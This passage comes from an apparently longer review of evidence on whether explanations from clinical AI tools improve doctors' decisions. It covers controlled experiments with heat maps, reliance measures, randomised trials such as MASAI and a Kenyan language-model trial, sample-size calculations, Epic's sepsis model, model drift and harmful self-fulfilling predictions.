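| Model | Change in accuracy, ratings only | Change in accuracy, ratings and heat maps |
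|---|---|---|
| Reasonably accurate | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
| Biased | −11.3 points | −9.1 points |

The heat maps recovered about two of the 11 points that clinicians lost with the biased model, a difference within the margin of error. The data are compatible with anything from a further loss of about three points to a gain of about seven. The maps may have helped somewhat, but even a seven-point gain would have undone only about two thirds of the loss.

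One of the biased models rated patients aged 80 or older as likely to have pneumonia. The researchers had trained it to recognise age and then presented it as a pneumonia model. Its heat map highlighted the bones, which become less dense with age, rather than the lungs. Some clinicians still diagnosed pneumonia in a patient who didn't have it.

Unlike the unfaithful maps that Adebayo's group found, this map gave a correct clue. To use it, a clinician had to realise that a sound pneumonia model would not rely on collarbones, and then act on that. Jabbour says that clinicians have to understand both the explanation and what it is communicating. Her participants were mostly generalists, and radiologists might have done better. But the bias was cruder than most faults a hospital is likely to meet, which makes the maps' small effect more worrying.

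### Separating the advice from the explanation

With the accurate model and its heat maps, clinicians improved by 4.4 points. But they improved by 2.9 points with the ratings alone, so the maps can take credit for only about 1.5. A study that compared unaided clinicians with clinicians who saw both would have credited "explainable AI" with the whole 4.4 points. To avoid this, an experiment needs three conditions:

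effect of the advice = accuracy with advice − accuracy unaided,

effect of the explanation = accuracy with advice and explanation − accuracy with advice.

Some recent studies report only the combined effect of predictions and explanations. In *Clinical usability of an explainable AI decision support tool*, 20 physicians each assessed ten patients with lung cancer, first alone and then with a logistic regression model's predictions and SHAP scores. Their accuracy in predicting whether the disease would be controlled rose from 57% to 65%. The SHAP scores may have contributed a lot to this gain, had no effect, or even slightly reduced accuracy.

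*Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues, 2026) reviews 51 studies. In one of them, 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. They were right 82.5% of the time alone, 87.7% with the software's prediction, and 88.5% with the prediction and a saliency map. The 0.8-point gain from adding the map was not significant. When the map led a surgeon to change a decision, the change was wrong 31% of the time.

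Researchers also have to report results separately for right and wrong advice. An explanation that makes clinicians more likely to follow the software will help when the software is right and do harm when it is wrong, so its average effect depends on how often the software is wrong. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an explanation raises clinicians' accuracy by 4 points on cases the model gets right and lowers it by 10 points on cases it gets wrong. If the model is right in nine cases out of ten, the explanation raises their accuracy by 0.9 × 4 − 0.1 × 10 = 2.6 points overall. At a hospital where the same model is right in only six cases out of ten, the explanation lowers their accuracy by 1.6 points. Chest X-ray networks have lost 30 points of accuracy or more when moved to a new hospital, so a good average from the developers' own hospital may not carry over.

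### Ten clinicians and a prototype network

Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues (2025), in *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence*, used all three conditions with a prototype network. Nine sonographers and one obstetric registrar estimated the age of a fetus from an ultrasound image of its head. Sonographers normally measure the head and consult a growth chart, but in this study they had to judge by eye, and the researchers point out that nobody is an expert at that.

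The clinicians judged 65 images in each of three stages, first on their own, then with the model's estimate, and finally with the estimate and its explanation. At least a day passed between stages. The model gave its estimate as a range of about two weeks. Its explanation consisted of heat maps and comparisons with earlier scans. The researchers had pruned the network so that four comparisons covered an average of 80% of its reasoning.

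On average, the clinicians' estimates were off by 23.5 days when they worked alone, 15.7 days when they saw the model's estimate, and 14.3 days when they also saw the explanation. The improvement from adding the explanation was not significant. The model alone was off by 9.4 days, so the average clinician would have done better by copying it every time.

Everyone went through the stages in the same order, so practice could also explain the final gain of 1.4 days. Practice is a less plausible explanation for the earlier, much larger gain, because the clinicians' estimates moved towards the model's. The share within the model's range doubled from 35% to 70%.

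Individual results varied widely around the average. With explanations, six clinicians became more accurate, by up to 7.1 days, and four became less accurate, by up to 4.6 days. The researchers could not use anything they knew beforehand, including age and experience, to predict who would benefit. One clinician whose error grew by 4.4 days reported losing interest in the algorithm's predictions and not looking at them. Another found the boxes and heat maps very confusing, because they often had no visible relation to the test image.

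Nicolson and colleagues read these differences as evidence that clinicians respond to explanations in different ways. That is probably true, but some of the spread may be ordinary variation. People who estimate by eye do better on some days than on others, even if nothing on the screen changes. To measure that variation, the researchers would have needed a group that repeated the second stage without explanations. One sign of a real effect is that clinicians who said afterwards that the explanations had helped them were generally the ones whose errors had shrunk, but with ten people, one or two unusual results can produce that pattern.

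### Measuring appropriate reliance

Nicolson and colleagues distinguish trust, which is an attitude, from reliance, which is behaviour. A clinician may say she distrusts a model and still move her estimate towards it. The usual measure of reliance is the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (first estimate − second estimate) / (first estimate − model's estimate).

Suppose a sonographer estimates 30 weeks, sees the model's estimate of 26, and revises hers to 27. Her weight of advice is (30 − 27) / (30 − 26) = 0.75. A value of 0 means she ignored the model, and 1 means she adopted its estimate. In the experiment, the average was 0.65 with the model's estimate alone and 0.71 with explanations, again not a significant difference.

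High reliance on a model is good only if its estimates are worth following. Nicolson and colleagues therefore count how often reliance was appropriate, by comparing the model's error with the clinician's own first error on the same image. Under-reliance means not moving towards the model's estimate when it was closer to the truth than the clinician's, and over-reliance means moving towards it when it was further away. This avoids having to decide how many days off a model can be before it counts as wrong. By this measure, reliance was appropriate for 65.8% of images without explanations and 69.2% with them, a difference that could be due to chance. In the last stage, these clinicians under-relied on this model about twice as often as they over-relied on it.

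The measure can count a change as over-reliance even when it improves the estimate. Suppose the fetus is 28 weeks old, the sonographer first says 29 and the model says 26. Her estimate is closer, so she ought to ignore the model. If she moves to 28, she is exactly right, but the change counts as over-reliance. Nicolson and colleagues accept this because they want to judge whether her behaviour was justified, not whether the result improved. A hospital would also care about the result, so it should look at the error in days alongside the reliance figures.

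In diagnosis, researchers more often give clinicians deliberately wrong advice and count how many follow it. That count also needs a comparison, because a doctor can make the same mistake without the advice. If, say, 35% of doctors give the software's wrong diagnosis after seeing it and 20% give it without seeing it, the advice accounts for only 15 of the 35 percentage points.

### Wrong advice with reasons attached

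*How machine-learning recommendations influence clinician treatment selections* (Jacobs, Pradier and colleagues, 2021) reports an experiment in which clinicians choosing antidepressants sometimes received deliberately wrong advice. The 220 participants, mostly psychiatrists, each saw 17 scenarios based on five invented patients. They chose a drug without a recommendation in five scenarios and with one in the other 12, where one in three recommendations was wrong. No real model produced the recommendations. Five specialists had scored 24 drugs for each patient, and clinicians received 1 point for a best choice, 0.5 for a fair one and 0 for a poor one.

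The design also included a placebo explanation, which stated only that the recommendations were based on patients' diagnostic codes and gave no information about the individual patient. The other two kinds of explanation were a list of four features of the patient's history that had supposedly led to the recommendation, and a set of prescribing rules written by experts, such as preferring a sedating drug for someone with insomnia. If the placebo changes decisions as much as a real explanation does, doctors are responding to the presence of an explanation rather than its content.

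| Explanation | Average score, correct advice | Average score, wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.394 | 0.298 |
| Placebo | 0.357 | 0.311 |
| Features of the patient's history | 0.397 | 0.262 |
| Prescribing rules | 0.390 | 0.327 |

The clinicians scored 0.357 without any recommendation. Correct recommendations didn't significantly raise that score, whichever explanation accompanied them. Wrong recommendations lowered it, and the score was lowest when the explanation was a list of features, the format most like the output of LIME or SHAP.

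The evidence from this study that explanations make bad advice more harmful is weaker than it looks, although people often cite the study for that claim. Clinicians scored significantly lower with wrong advice and a list of features than with no advice, but that comparison mixes the effect of the wrong advice with the effect of the explanation. Comparing wrong advice with and without the feature list isolates the explanation, and that gap (0.262 against 0.298) is small enough to be chance. The study does show fairly well that none of the explanations protected clinicians from wrong advice.

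The setting also made it harder for explanations to help. Participants could not learn how reliable the software was, because the researchers told them that each recommendation came from a different model. In a hospital, a doctor who has used a tool for months has some idea of when it fails.

Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, studied how doctors choose doses of fluid and blood-pressure drugs for patients with sepsis. These doses have no agreed right answer, so the study could measure how much doctors changed their prescriptions but not whether the changes were improvements. Each of 86 intensive-care doctors saw 16 cases under four conditions: no extra information, the doses other doctors had chosen, an AI's suggested doses, or those suggested doses with a list of the most important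 variables. Adding the explanation did not increase the AI's influence. Compared with having no extra information, doctors changed the fluid dose by 70 ml an hour after seeing their peers' choices, 90 after seeing the AI's suggestion and 85 after seeing the suggestion with its explanation.

Nagendran and colleagues suggest several possible reasons. The suggestion alone may already have moved doctors as far as they were willing to go, or the explanation may have been too basic to persuade anyone. Some participants said the listed variables did not seem physiologically plausible. If this made them more cautious, the effect might even be good, but the experiment can't show whether it was.

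More realistic simulations also found that AI advice often changes physicians' decisions. In *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, physicians changed their prescription in 105 of 228 trials after they saw what the AI suggested. In the simulation described in *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI*, physicians examined a mannequin and then prescribed for six patients with sepsis while a device recorded where they looked. According to Ud Din and colleagues, physicians looked at the explanations no more when the advice was unsafe than when it was safe, although unsafe advice is when they most need to read them if explanations are supposed to work as a safety check.

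### Explanations in a doctor's own terms

The best evidence in favour of explanations comes from skin cancer diagnosis. Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues (2025), in *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, gave 76 dermatologists 16 close-up images of melanomas and harmless moles. In one phase the dermatologists saw each image with only the software's diagnosis. In the next they saw the same images and diagnoses with a written explanation in dermatologists' terms and the region of the lesion each term referred to. The researchers had trained the software's neural network on explanations written by dermatologists. On images from other sources, it was about as accurate as an ordinary network (76.9% against 77.1%).

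The dermatologists' balanced accuracy, the average of their accuracy on melanomas and their accuracy on moles, rose from 79.9% to 82.7%. Because they had advice in both phases, this comparison separates the effect of the explanation from that of the advice, which many favourable studies do not do. The gain is statistically significant but small, roughly half an image per dermatologist on 16 images. Thirty-four dermatologists improved, 20 got worse and 22 did not change.

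The order of the phases is again a problem, because every dermatologist saw each image with plain advice first and with the explanation later. Some of the 2.8 points may therefore come from having a second look. The researchers could have measured this by showing half of the dermatologists the explained version first. The same group's earlier experiment, *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* (Chanda, Hauser and colleagues, 2024), reported that explanations increased clinicians' trust and confidence. The 2025 study used eye tracking partly because such self-reports can reflect what people think the researchers want to hear. It found that dermatologists' eyes stopped at more points when they disagreed with the software, a sign of greater mental effort.

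In *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays*, Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2023) asked physicians to diagnose chest X-rays with written advice, which the researchers labelled as coming from an AI or from a human radiologist. Some X-rays also had a mark showing where the condition was. The mark raised the accuracy of internal-medicine and emergency physicians by 5.66%. Radiologists gained 3.41%, which was not statistically significant. These results don't establish that less specialised doctors benefit more, because the two gains are fairly close and each has a wide margin of error. A larger benefit for them is plausible, though, since an emergency physician may not know where on the film to look.

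All the advice in this experiment was correct, so a participant who copied every diagnosis would have scored 100%. The study therefore can't show how a mark affects participants when the software is wrong. The mark also indicated where the disease was, which is not necessarily what a network based its output on. The result is good evidence that pointing at a lesion helps people see it, but much weaker evidence that doctors benefit from knowing how a model works.

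### What 51 imaging studies add up to

The review by Ud Din and colleagues covers studies published up to November 2025 in which clinicians evaluated explanations of medical images. The table gives the results for studies that measured an outcome directly.

| Outcome | Studies that measured it | Studies with a positive result |
|---|---|---|
| Clinicians understood the explanation | 33 | 25 |
| Trust or confidence rose | 33 | 24 |
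| Decisions or diagnoses improved | 34 | 23 |
| Clinicians considered it useful in practice | 22 | 20 |
| Clinicians were safer against the model's mistakes | 6 | 2 |

The review found better decisions in 23 of 34 studies, but this count mixes the effect of explanations with the effect of the software's advice, because the baseline could be either unaided clinicians or clinicians with unexplained software. The 23 include the study of 35 neurosurgeons, in which the prediction produced almost all of the gain. The share of studies in which the explanation itself improved decisions must therefore be lower, but the review doesn't give enough detail to say by how much.

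The studies were also small, with ten clinicians or fewer in about two thirds of them. The reviewers rated 31 at high risk of bias and only eight at low risk. Those eight reported less encouraging results than the rest. In one, with 28 clinicians diagnosing breast cancer, more detailed explanations were harder to understand and lowered diagnostic accuracy, while trust stayed the same. In another, 45 emergency physicians used a model with Grad-CAM maps during real shifts and did not change their diagnoses.

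The bottom row of the table has the fewest studies, although Jabbour's experiment suggests it matters most. In one of the six studies, ten clinicians followed the software in 86% of cases, even when the researchers had chosen cases it got wrong. The review also describes a larger experiment, which it left out of its counts because the explanations were made by people rather than software. In that experiment, 92 radiologists made 2,760 decisions, and neither heat maps nor heat maps with numbers made them less likely to follow wrong suggestions.

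In their review, Ud Din and colleagues conclude that the type of explanation matters. Most studies tested heat maps and similar methods, which often raised trust but rarely improved decisions in the better experiments. Explanations based on examples or named concepts did better. In one experiment with 16 clinicians, the software showed similar past cases, and accuracy rose from 78.8% to 80.9%. In another experiment with ten clinicians, the software presented the evidence for and against a diagnosis, and the clinicians became more accurate and better at judging when to trust the software. The reviewers think these formats work because doctors have to compare alternatives instead of just glancing at a highlighted region.

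That is a reasonable hypothesis, but there is little evidence for it. Only 11 studies used examples and six used concepts. In the largest study with examples, which randomly assigned 118 people to different kinds of explanation, those who saw counterfactual images reported better understanding and more trust. But the participants were not experts, and better understanding and more trust do not necessarily mean better accuracy. In one study of prostate scans, heat maps did not help ten radiologists. In another, seven radiologists scored lesions better when they saw concepts. These studies also differed in design and size, so the type of explanation may have little to do with the different results. Nicolson's prototype network also used examples as explanations, and they produced no clear gain. In another experiment, prototypes and concept scores made six clinicians more confident in the model's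 predictions, both right and wrong.

To settle this, a study would have to compare heat maps, examples and concepts among similar clinicians, using the same cases and the same model, and some of the model's advice would have to be wrong. The reviewers found very few studies that compared types of explanation within one clinical task.

### Explanations from conversational AI

Chatbots built on large language models can explain their suggestions in ordinary sentences, so doctors don't have to interpret a heatmap. Researchers have begun to test whether the format of these explanations matters. In *Optimal presentation of decision explanations*, Chu, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked 22 general practitioners to tell apart lung conditions that look alike, such as early cancer, tuberculosis and inflammation. Each doctor diagnosed 40 patients with a conversational assistant, which explained its suggestions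 as a decision tree, a flowchart, a table or text with the key evidence highlighted. The researchers controlled how often the suggestions were wrong.

The format had no significant effect on accuracy. But the doctors trusted and preferred highlighted text most, found decision trees the least tiring, and took longest with flowcharts. Chu's group had predicted that decision trees would be best for accuracy, speed and trust.

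The doctors were right 97.5% of the time when the assistant was more reliable and 95.5% when it was less reliable, so a better format had little room to improve their accuracy. They may have done so well because they chose from only three answers and had 90 seconds with the patient's notes before they saw the advice. Every condition included an explanation, so the experiment can't show whether any format was better than no explanation. It shows only that the doctors' preferences among the formats didn't match their accuracy with them.

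*Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* describes a harder test. Physicians interviewed simulated patients by voice and were randomly assigned to work with or without an AI assistant on each case. The researchers deliberately chose difficult cases. They expected the assistant to make physicians more accurate but also more likely to submit its wrong diagnoses. A study of chatbot explanations would do well to copy that design and add a group that sees the suggestions without the reasons.

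### What clinicians say they want

Clinicians usually respond favourably when researchers ask them about explanations, and the wording of the question sometimes encourages this. *Explainable AI in Diagnostic Radiology for Neurological Disorders* reports a survey that gave doctors a short introduction to explainable AI, with a heat map of a brain tumour as an example, then asked whether explainability would "build your confidence and make you feel more comfortable" with such systems. A doctor could truthfully say yes even if heat maps did not improve their diagnoses.

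In interviews, Haas, Högemann and Thomas (2026, *Prescribing a dose of transparency*) showed 15 German heart specialists and other cardiovascular staff three explanations of the same prediction, that a patient's heart failure was about to get worse. Most preferred SHAP because they could take in its chart quickly. They liked counterfactuals, which show what would have to change for the risk to fall, because these suggested something to do, but the researchers warn against reading them as treatment advice. The participants found simple if-then rules too superficial. The study did not test whether any of the three explanations led to better decisions.

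For *Investigating How Clinicians Form Trust in an AI-Based Mental Health Model* (2025), Kelly, Bhardwaj and colleagues interviewed psychologists at the Danish internet clinic for which PrISM was designed. The psychologists trusted the model more when it showed its uncertainty, listed the evidence for and against each treatment, and used scores like the ones on their own questionnaires. But they would rely on it only for low-risk work, such as screening patients before an interview.

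Such preferences are a poor guide to what improves decisions, though they are useful to designers because doctors may ignore a tool they dislike. In Nagendran's experiment, doctors' ratings of how useful the explanations were had no relation to how closely they followed the explained advice. In the antidepressant study, clinicians who said they were extremely familiar with machine learning rated the recommendations as more helpful than others did, yet chose the recommended drug only 5% of the time, compared with 34% among those who said they were not at all familiar. Ud Din and colleagues cite a study in which 27 ophthalmologists tended to overestimate how well they understood the explanations. Nicolson's ten clinicians are a partial exception, because their opinion of the explanations did match their results. But over the course of the study, their average agreement that they would be comfortable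 using such software in their own practice fell from 4.3 to 3.5 on a five-point scale.

Clinicians also ask for evidence that a model works. The Danish psychologists wanted continuing data on the model's performance, and one of Nicolson's participants wrote that proof of the algorithm's accuracy was all the explanation needed to use it with confidence. The intensive-care doctors rated the usefulness of the explanations they had seen at about 2 out of 5 on average. Asked how important different kinds of evidence would be to their use of an AI system, they rated observational studies 3.01 and randomised trials 3.33.

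## Randomised trials and monitoring of clinical AI in use

Most clinical AI products lack the randomised trial evidence that the intensive-care doctors rated above observational studies. Researchers have run some large trials with real patients, though, and the best known is in breast screening.

### Breast screening in Sweden

In standard Swedish screening, two radiologists read every mammogram. In the MASAI trial, researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to this routine or to reading supported by Transpara, a commercial program that scores each examination from 1 to 10. One radiologist read examinations scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. The program also helped the radiologists detect cancers.

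The main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which are cancers that screening missed and that were found before the next round or within two years of the last one. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the final result. The first row of the table comes from an earlier analysis of the same women, which Sánchez (2026) summarises in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of how AI affects doctors' diagnoses.

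| Outcome | With Transpara | Two radiologists, no software |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity (share of all cancers that screening found) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity (share of women without cancer whom screening cleared) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The radiologists' reading workload also fell by 44%.

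MASAI was a non-inferiority trial, designed to show that the interval-cancer rate with the software was no more than 20% higher than with standard reading. The rate with the software was 0.88 times the standard rate, and the data are compatible with ratios from 0.65 to 1.18. The upper end is just under the limit of 1.20, so the software passed. But the range includes 1, so the trial didn't show that the software prevents interval cancers.

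Each group had about 53,000 women, so radiologists using Transpara found roughly 74 more cancers, but only about 11 fewer women later had an interval cancer. Some of the other 60 or so cancers would probably have turned up at the next screening, and finding them early may help. Others might never have made the woman ill (overdiagnosis), and treating those does only harm. Sánchez points out that none of the three MASAI analyses measured overdiagnosis or deaths from breast cancer.

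The rise in sensitivity partly follows from the result in the first row. Sensitivity is the number of cancers found at screening divided by that number plus the interval cancers, so finding more cancers raises it even if no interval cancer is prevented. With 6.4 cancers found and interval cancers unchanged at 1.76, sensitivity would still have risen to 78.4%.

MASAI still comes close to what London asked for, since it prospectively compared the software with standard care in the people who would use it. It does not show which part of the software helped, because the software both determined how many radiologists read an examination and supported detection, and no group of women received only one of these functions.

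Sánchez describes a colonoscopy trial with 685 patients in which detection software raised the share of patients found to have at least one adenoma (a growth that can turn into cancer) from 40.4% to 54.8%. The gain was mostly in small adenomas. Neither this trial nor a second one with 1,058 patients measured how many people later developed bowel cancer.

### A language model in Kenyan clinics

Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, tested a language model in 16 clinics in Nairobi and neighbouring Kiambu. Clinical officers, who have a three-year diploma and often no senior colleague to ask, provide much of Kenya's primary care. The software worked inside the electronic record and gave advice automatically as the officer typed. The researchers randomised 103 officers rather than individual patients, because an officer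 who had seen advice for one patient couldn't realistically ignore it when treating the next.

The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, as judged by experts. It occurred in 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) whose officer had the software and in 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) whose officer did not. After the researchers adjusted for clinic and officer, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the software, but the data are compatible with anything from 45% lower to 8% higher.

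The raw and adjusted figures point in opposite directions, probably because the clinics contributed unequally to the two groups. One clinic supplied 23% of the patients in the software group and 9% of those in the other group, so if failures were more common there, the software would look worse in the raw figures than it is. Either way, the difference between the groups could be due to chance.

Some intermediate results were better with the software. Experts who reviewed 2,000 of the consultations more often judged the diagnosis and treatment plan appropriate when the officer had it. Antibiotic spending was about 15 US cents lower per patient, and running the model cost about 4 cents. But officers with the software identified slightly fewer people as at risk of diabetes. The researchers tested many such outcomes without correcting for multiple comparisons, so one or two of the differences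 may be due to chance.

Better notes may not have led to better health because few patients were going to do badly anyway. The officers also often didn't follow the advice. Experts reviewed 1,000 cases in which the software had raised its most serious alert and rated its advice as mostly or definitely safe and appropriate in 92%. Officers followed it fully in 19.5% of cases and not at all in 23.2%. In 72% of cases, the experts thought the officer's response was not clinically justified. The advice was in ordinary language, so being able to read it was evidently not enough to get officers to act on it.

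*Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* reports on such a system in 16 Kenyan clinics in 2024. Physicians checked 1,469 records and found actively harmful recommendations in 115 of them (7.8%), so following all of the system's advice would have been a mistake. Of those harmful recommendations, 67 reached the final notes. In 118 records, the advice removed a risk that was in the clinician's own first draft. The system therefore removed more risks than it introduced, but these counts don't show how serious each risk was.

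### How many trials there are, and what they measure

No review covers every trial, and reviewers differ on which trials to include. *Randomised controlled trials evaluating artificial intelligence in clinical practice* (Han, Acosta and colleagues, 2024) found 86 trials published between 2018 and November 2023. The main result favoured the AI in 70 of them (81%) and showed no significant effect in 15. For example, software that picked out patients with an irregular heartbeat and a high risk of stroke did not lead doctors to prescribe more blood thinners. In the remaining trial, an AI system working alone did significantly worse than clinicians.

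Of the 86 trials, 46 had a main outcome about diagnosis, such as the number of adenomas found, and seven had one about doctors' decisions. The other 33 (38%) measured how well care was managed or how patients felt and behaved. The share that measured patient outcomes is smaller than 38%, because the 33 include trials that counted things like whether patients turned up for a referral.

A newer review, *Effectiveness of Artificial Intelligence Systems in Healthcare* (Ceccarelli, Montagnani and colleagues, 2026), searched up to January 2026 but included only 54 trials, because it had stricter rules about what counted as AI in a real setting. Forty trials had a positive result, nine neutral, four mixed and one negative. The largest group, with 22 trials, tested conversational and adaptive software, such as programs that coach people with chronic diseases. *Artificial intelligence in cardiovascular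 care*, a review with a search updated in April 2026, found 31 trials in that field alone, with almost 1.7 million patients in total.

Studies of AI in treatment decisions, where patient outcomes would matter most, still rarely measure them. In *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, Strong, Rogers and colleagues (2026) reviewed 140 studies of people and AI working together, not all of them randomised. Only four of the 26 studies about choosing or planning treatment used patients' clinical outcomes to measure success.

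Success rates of 74% and 81% are suspiciously high, and Han and colleagues think that unfavourable trials probably went unpublished. They also left out linear scores such as logistic regression, so their figures don't show whether black boxes do better or worse in trials than the short formulas that Rudin recommends.

### Has a trial randomised the explanation?

Han and colleagues sort all 86 trials by what the researchers compared. Of these, 58 compared clinicians using AI with clinicians working without it, 20 compared AI with routine care, and eight compared AI directly with clinicians. The categories do not include a comparison of the same AI advice with and without an explanation. The experiment with the deliberately biased pneumonia models did randomise heat maps, but its clinicians read case descriptions, and their answers did not affect any patient's treatment.

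*Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* reports an experiment in which clinicians chose insulin doses under four conditions: without software, with a dose recommendation alone, with a recommendation and an explanation, and with a deliberately faulty explanation. The recommendation alone did little to improve their accuracy, but the reasonable explanation improved it significantly. This gives some support to defenders of explanation, and it differs from the results of most of the heat-map experiments. However, the experiment measured clinicians' accuracy, so it doesn't show whether patients' diabetes would be better controlled.

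*Artificial Intelligence in Gastroenterology* calls for prospective studies that compare a prediction alone, a prediction with an explanation, and a version that also gives the model's uncertainty. Such a trial would have to be large. In the pneumonia experiment, clinicians' estimated accuracy was 75.9% with the sound model's ratings and 77.4% with ratings and heat maps. If explanations really have an effect of about that size, researchers would need roughly 12,500 independent decisions in each arm to detect it.

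### How many decisions a trial needs

That figure comes from a standard formula for comparing two proportions:

*n* per arm = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)².

Here *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the shares of correct decisions in the two arms. The value 1.96 corresponds to a 5% chance of reporting a difference when none exists, and 0.84 to an 80% chance (the "power") of detecting a real one. If a tool raises correct decisions from 80% to 82%, the trial needs 7.85 × 0.3076 / 0.0004, or about 6,000 decisions per arm. Because the difference is squared, detecting a rise from 80% to 81% requires more than four times as many.

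The median trial in the review by Han and colleagues had 359 patients. With about 180 patients per arm, researchers could reliably detect a rise from 80% only if it reached slightly above 90%, and few tools produce an improvement that large.

Decisions also have to be independent, and those made by one doctor usually aren't, because a careful doctor is careful with every patient. Statisticians correct for this by multiplying *n* by 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ, where *m* is the number of patients per doctor and ρ (rho) measures how similar one doctor's results are. With 100 patients per doctor and a ρ of 0.02, the 6,000 becomes about 18,000. This correction mattered in the Kenyan trial, which had about 94 patients per officer.

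Effects on rare outcomes are even harder to detect. In the Kenyan trial, 17 patients in the control group and 14 in the software group died or went into hospital. To detect a fall in such events from, say, 3.7 to 2.8 per 1,000 patients, a trial would need about 63,000 patients per arm by the same formula, before any correction for clustering. Agweyu and colleagues cite simulations in which the required total also exceeded 100,000 patients, and they decided not to extend the trial.

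### A harmed minority inside a good average

A trial can be large enough for the average and still miss serious harm to a few. Imagine that the tool in the 6,000-decision trial makes decisions worse for one patient in a hundred, perhaps people with a rare combination of illnesses. Their share of correct decisions falls by 20 points, from 80% to 60%, while everyone else gains two points. The average still rises:

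0.99 × 2 − 0.01 × 20 = 1.78 points.

The researchers would most likely report a success. Each arm contains only 60 of the harmed patients, and by the formula, detecting a fall from 80% to 60% requires about 79 per arm. With 60, the chance of detecting that fall is about 69%.

Even that chance assumes the researchers picked out this group before the trial began. If they check 20 different groups and tighten the threshold to avoid false alarms, the chance drops to about 28%. If the group isn't on their list, or nobody recorded what its members have in common, they have no chance.

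A trial can show a benefit on average and still miss harm to a small group of patients. This is the best argument for reading a model as well as testing it. Asthma patients were such a group in the pneumonia data, and researchers found the problem by reading one rule, which gave these patients a lower risk of death. Reading a model reveals a harm only if the harm is visible in the model's form. If a neural network does badly on scans of people with scoliosis, no line in it will show this, and a larger trial with a planned subgroup analysis is more likely to find the problem.

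### Epic's sepsis model

Hospitals often adopt a tool before testing it. Epic, which supplies electronic health records, offered hospitals a model that warns of sepsis. Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, say that more than half of American hospitals had it. When independent researchers tested it on hospital patients, it missed 67% of those with sepsis yet raised alerts for 18% of all patients. Its AUC was only 0.63.

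At those rates, if seven of every 100 hospital patients develop sepsis, the model catches two or three of them and raises 18 alerts, so a nurse who responds to every alert finds sepsis about one time in eight. Han and colleagues quote the evaluation's conclusion that the model performed "substantially worse" than its developer had reported and that its alerts placed a heavy burden on staff.

The model was a form of logistic regression, but Epic kept the formula secret, so for hospitals it was a black box. Publishing the formula would have met part of Rudin's demand, and doctors could have examined the variables and perhaps objected to some. But they couldn't have learned from the formula that the model would miss two thirds of cases. Finding that out required running the model on patients whose outcomes were known, which a single hospital could have done with old records before switching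 it on.

According to Sánchez, daily use did not reveal the problem either. A nurse notices a false alarm, but a missed case looks like a patient who became ill, and no one on the ward sees the model's overall error rate.

### Drift, and why a hospital has to keep checking

A model that works when it is installed may become less accurate as the hospital's scanners, patients or testing habits change, a decline called drift.

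*Shaping the Future of AI in Organ Transplantation* (Kourounis, Gilbert and colleagues, 2026), a position paper for the European Society for Organ Transplantation, explains that regulators authorise medical AI as "locked" models, which change only through reviewed updates. Locking stops a model from altering itself unsupervised, but it also means the model won't adapt. The paper suggests using patient registries to monitor for drift and says that regulators' expectations for this monitoring are not yet fully defined.

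A hospital can't rely on validation done elsewhere. Abulibdeh and colleagues report that Watson for Oncology, IBM's cancer program, matched only 33% of doctors' decisions in Denmark and 12% of their decisions on stomach cancer in China. The disagreement doesn't prove that Watson was wrong, since the local doctors may have been, but hospitals should investigate when agreement is as low as 12%.

The usual remedy is to test the unchanged model on the hospital's own patients before adoption, then again at intervals and after any change of equipment or software. Such a test can also lead to a simple repair. For example, the chest X-ray network that almost stopped reporting fluid in the lungs at Stanford needed only a new cut-off.

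A hospital can detect drift sooner when the disease is more common. Based on MASAI's figures, a screening centre would need about 240 cancers, or about 30,000 women screened, to measure its own sensitivity to within five percentage points. It would also have to wait two years for the interval cancers to appear. A small centre would find out about drift too late this way, but it can check other things immediately, such as whether the share of examinations scoring 10 has suddenly changed. A sudden change is a good reason to investigate, though it doesn't show that the software is making more mistakes.

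Early checks are probably the most valuable. Abulibdeh and colleagues cite an analysis of 950 authorised AI devices in which 6% had been involved in recalls, nearly half of them within a year of clearance.

### When an accurate prediction makes patients worse

Van Amsterdam and colleagues (2025), in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, show that a model can harm patients while its predictions still look accurate, so checking accuracy in use can miss the harm. One of their examples is radiotherapy for tumours that grow at different speeds.

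A hospital has treated every patient with radiotherapy. Of 100 patients with fast-growing tumours, 30 survive for two years, and of 100 with slow-growing tumours, 60 do. A model trained on these records correctly predicts a 30% chance of two-year survival for patients with fast-growing tumours and 60% for those with slow-growing ones. The hospital then stops giving radiotherapy to patients with a poor predicted outlook, to spare them the burden of treatment. But fast-growing tumours respond particularly well to radiotherapy, and without it only ten of every 100 patients with them survive for two years.

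| | Fast-growing: survivors per 100 | Slow-growing: survivors per 100 | Model's AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before (everyone gets radiotherapy) | 30 | 60 | 0.65 |
| After (fast-growing tumours go untreated) | 10 | 60 | 0.77 |

Twenty more people have died, but the model now separates survivors from non-survivors better than before, so a team that monitors only the AUC would see an improvement. Monitoring calibration would show that 10% of patients survive where the model predicted 30%. The team might then conclude that the model was too optimistic and recalibrate it to 10%, which would give the next doctor an even stronger reason not to treat.

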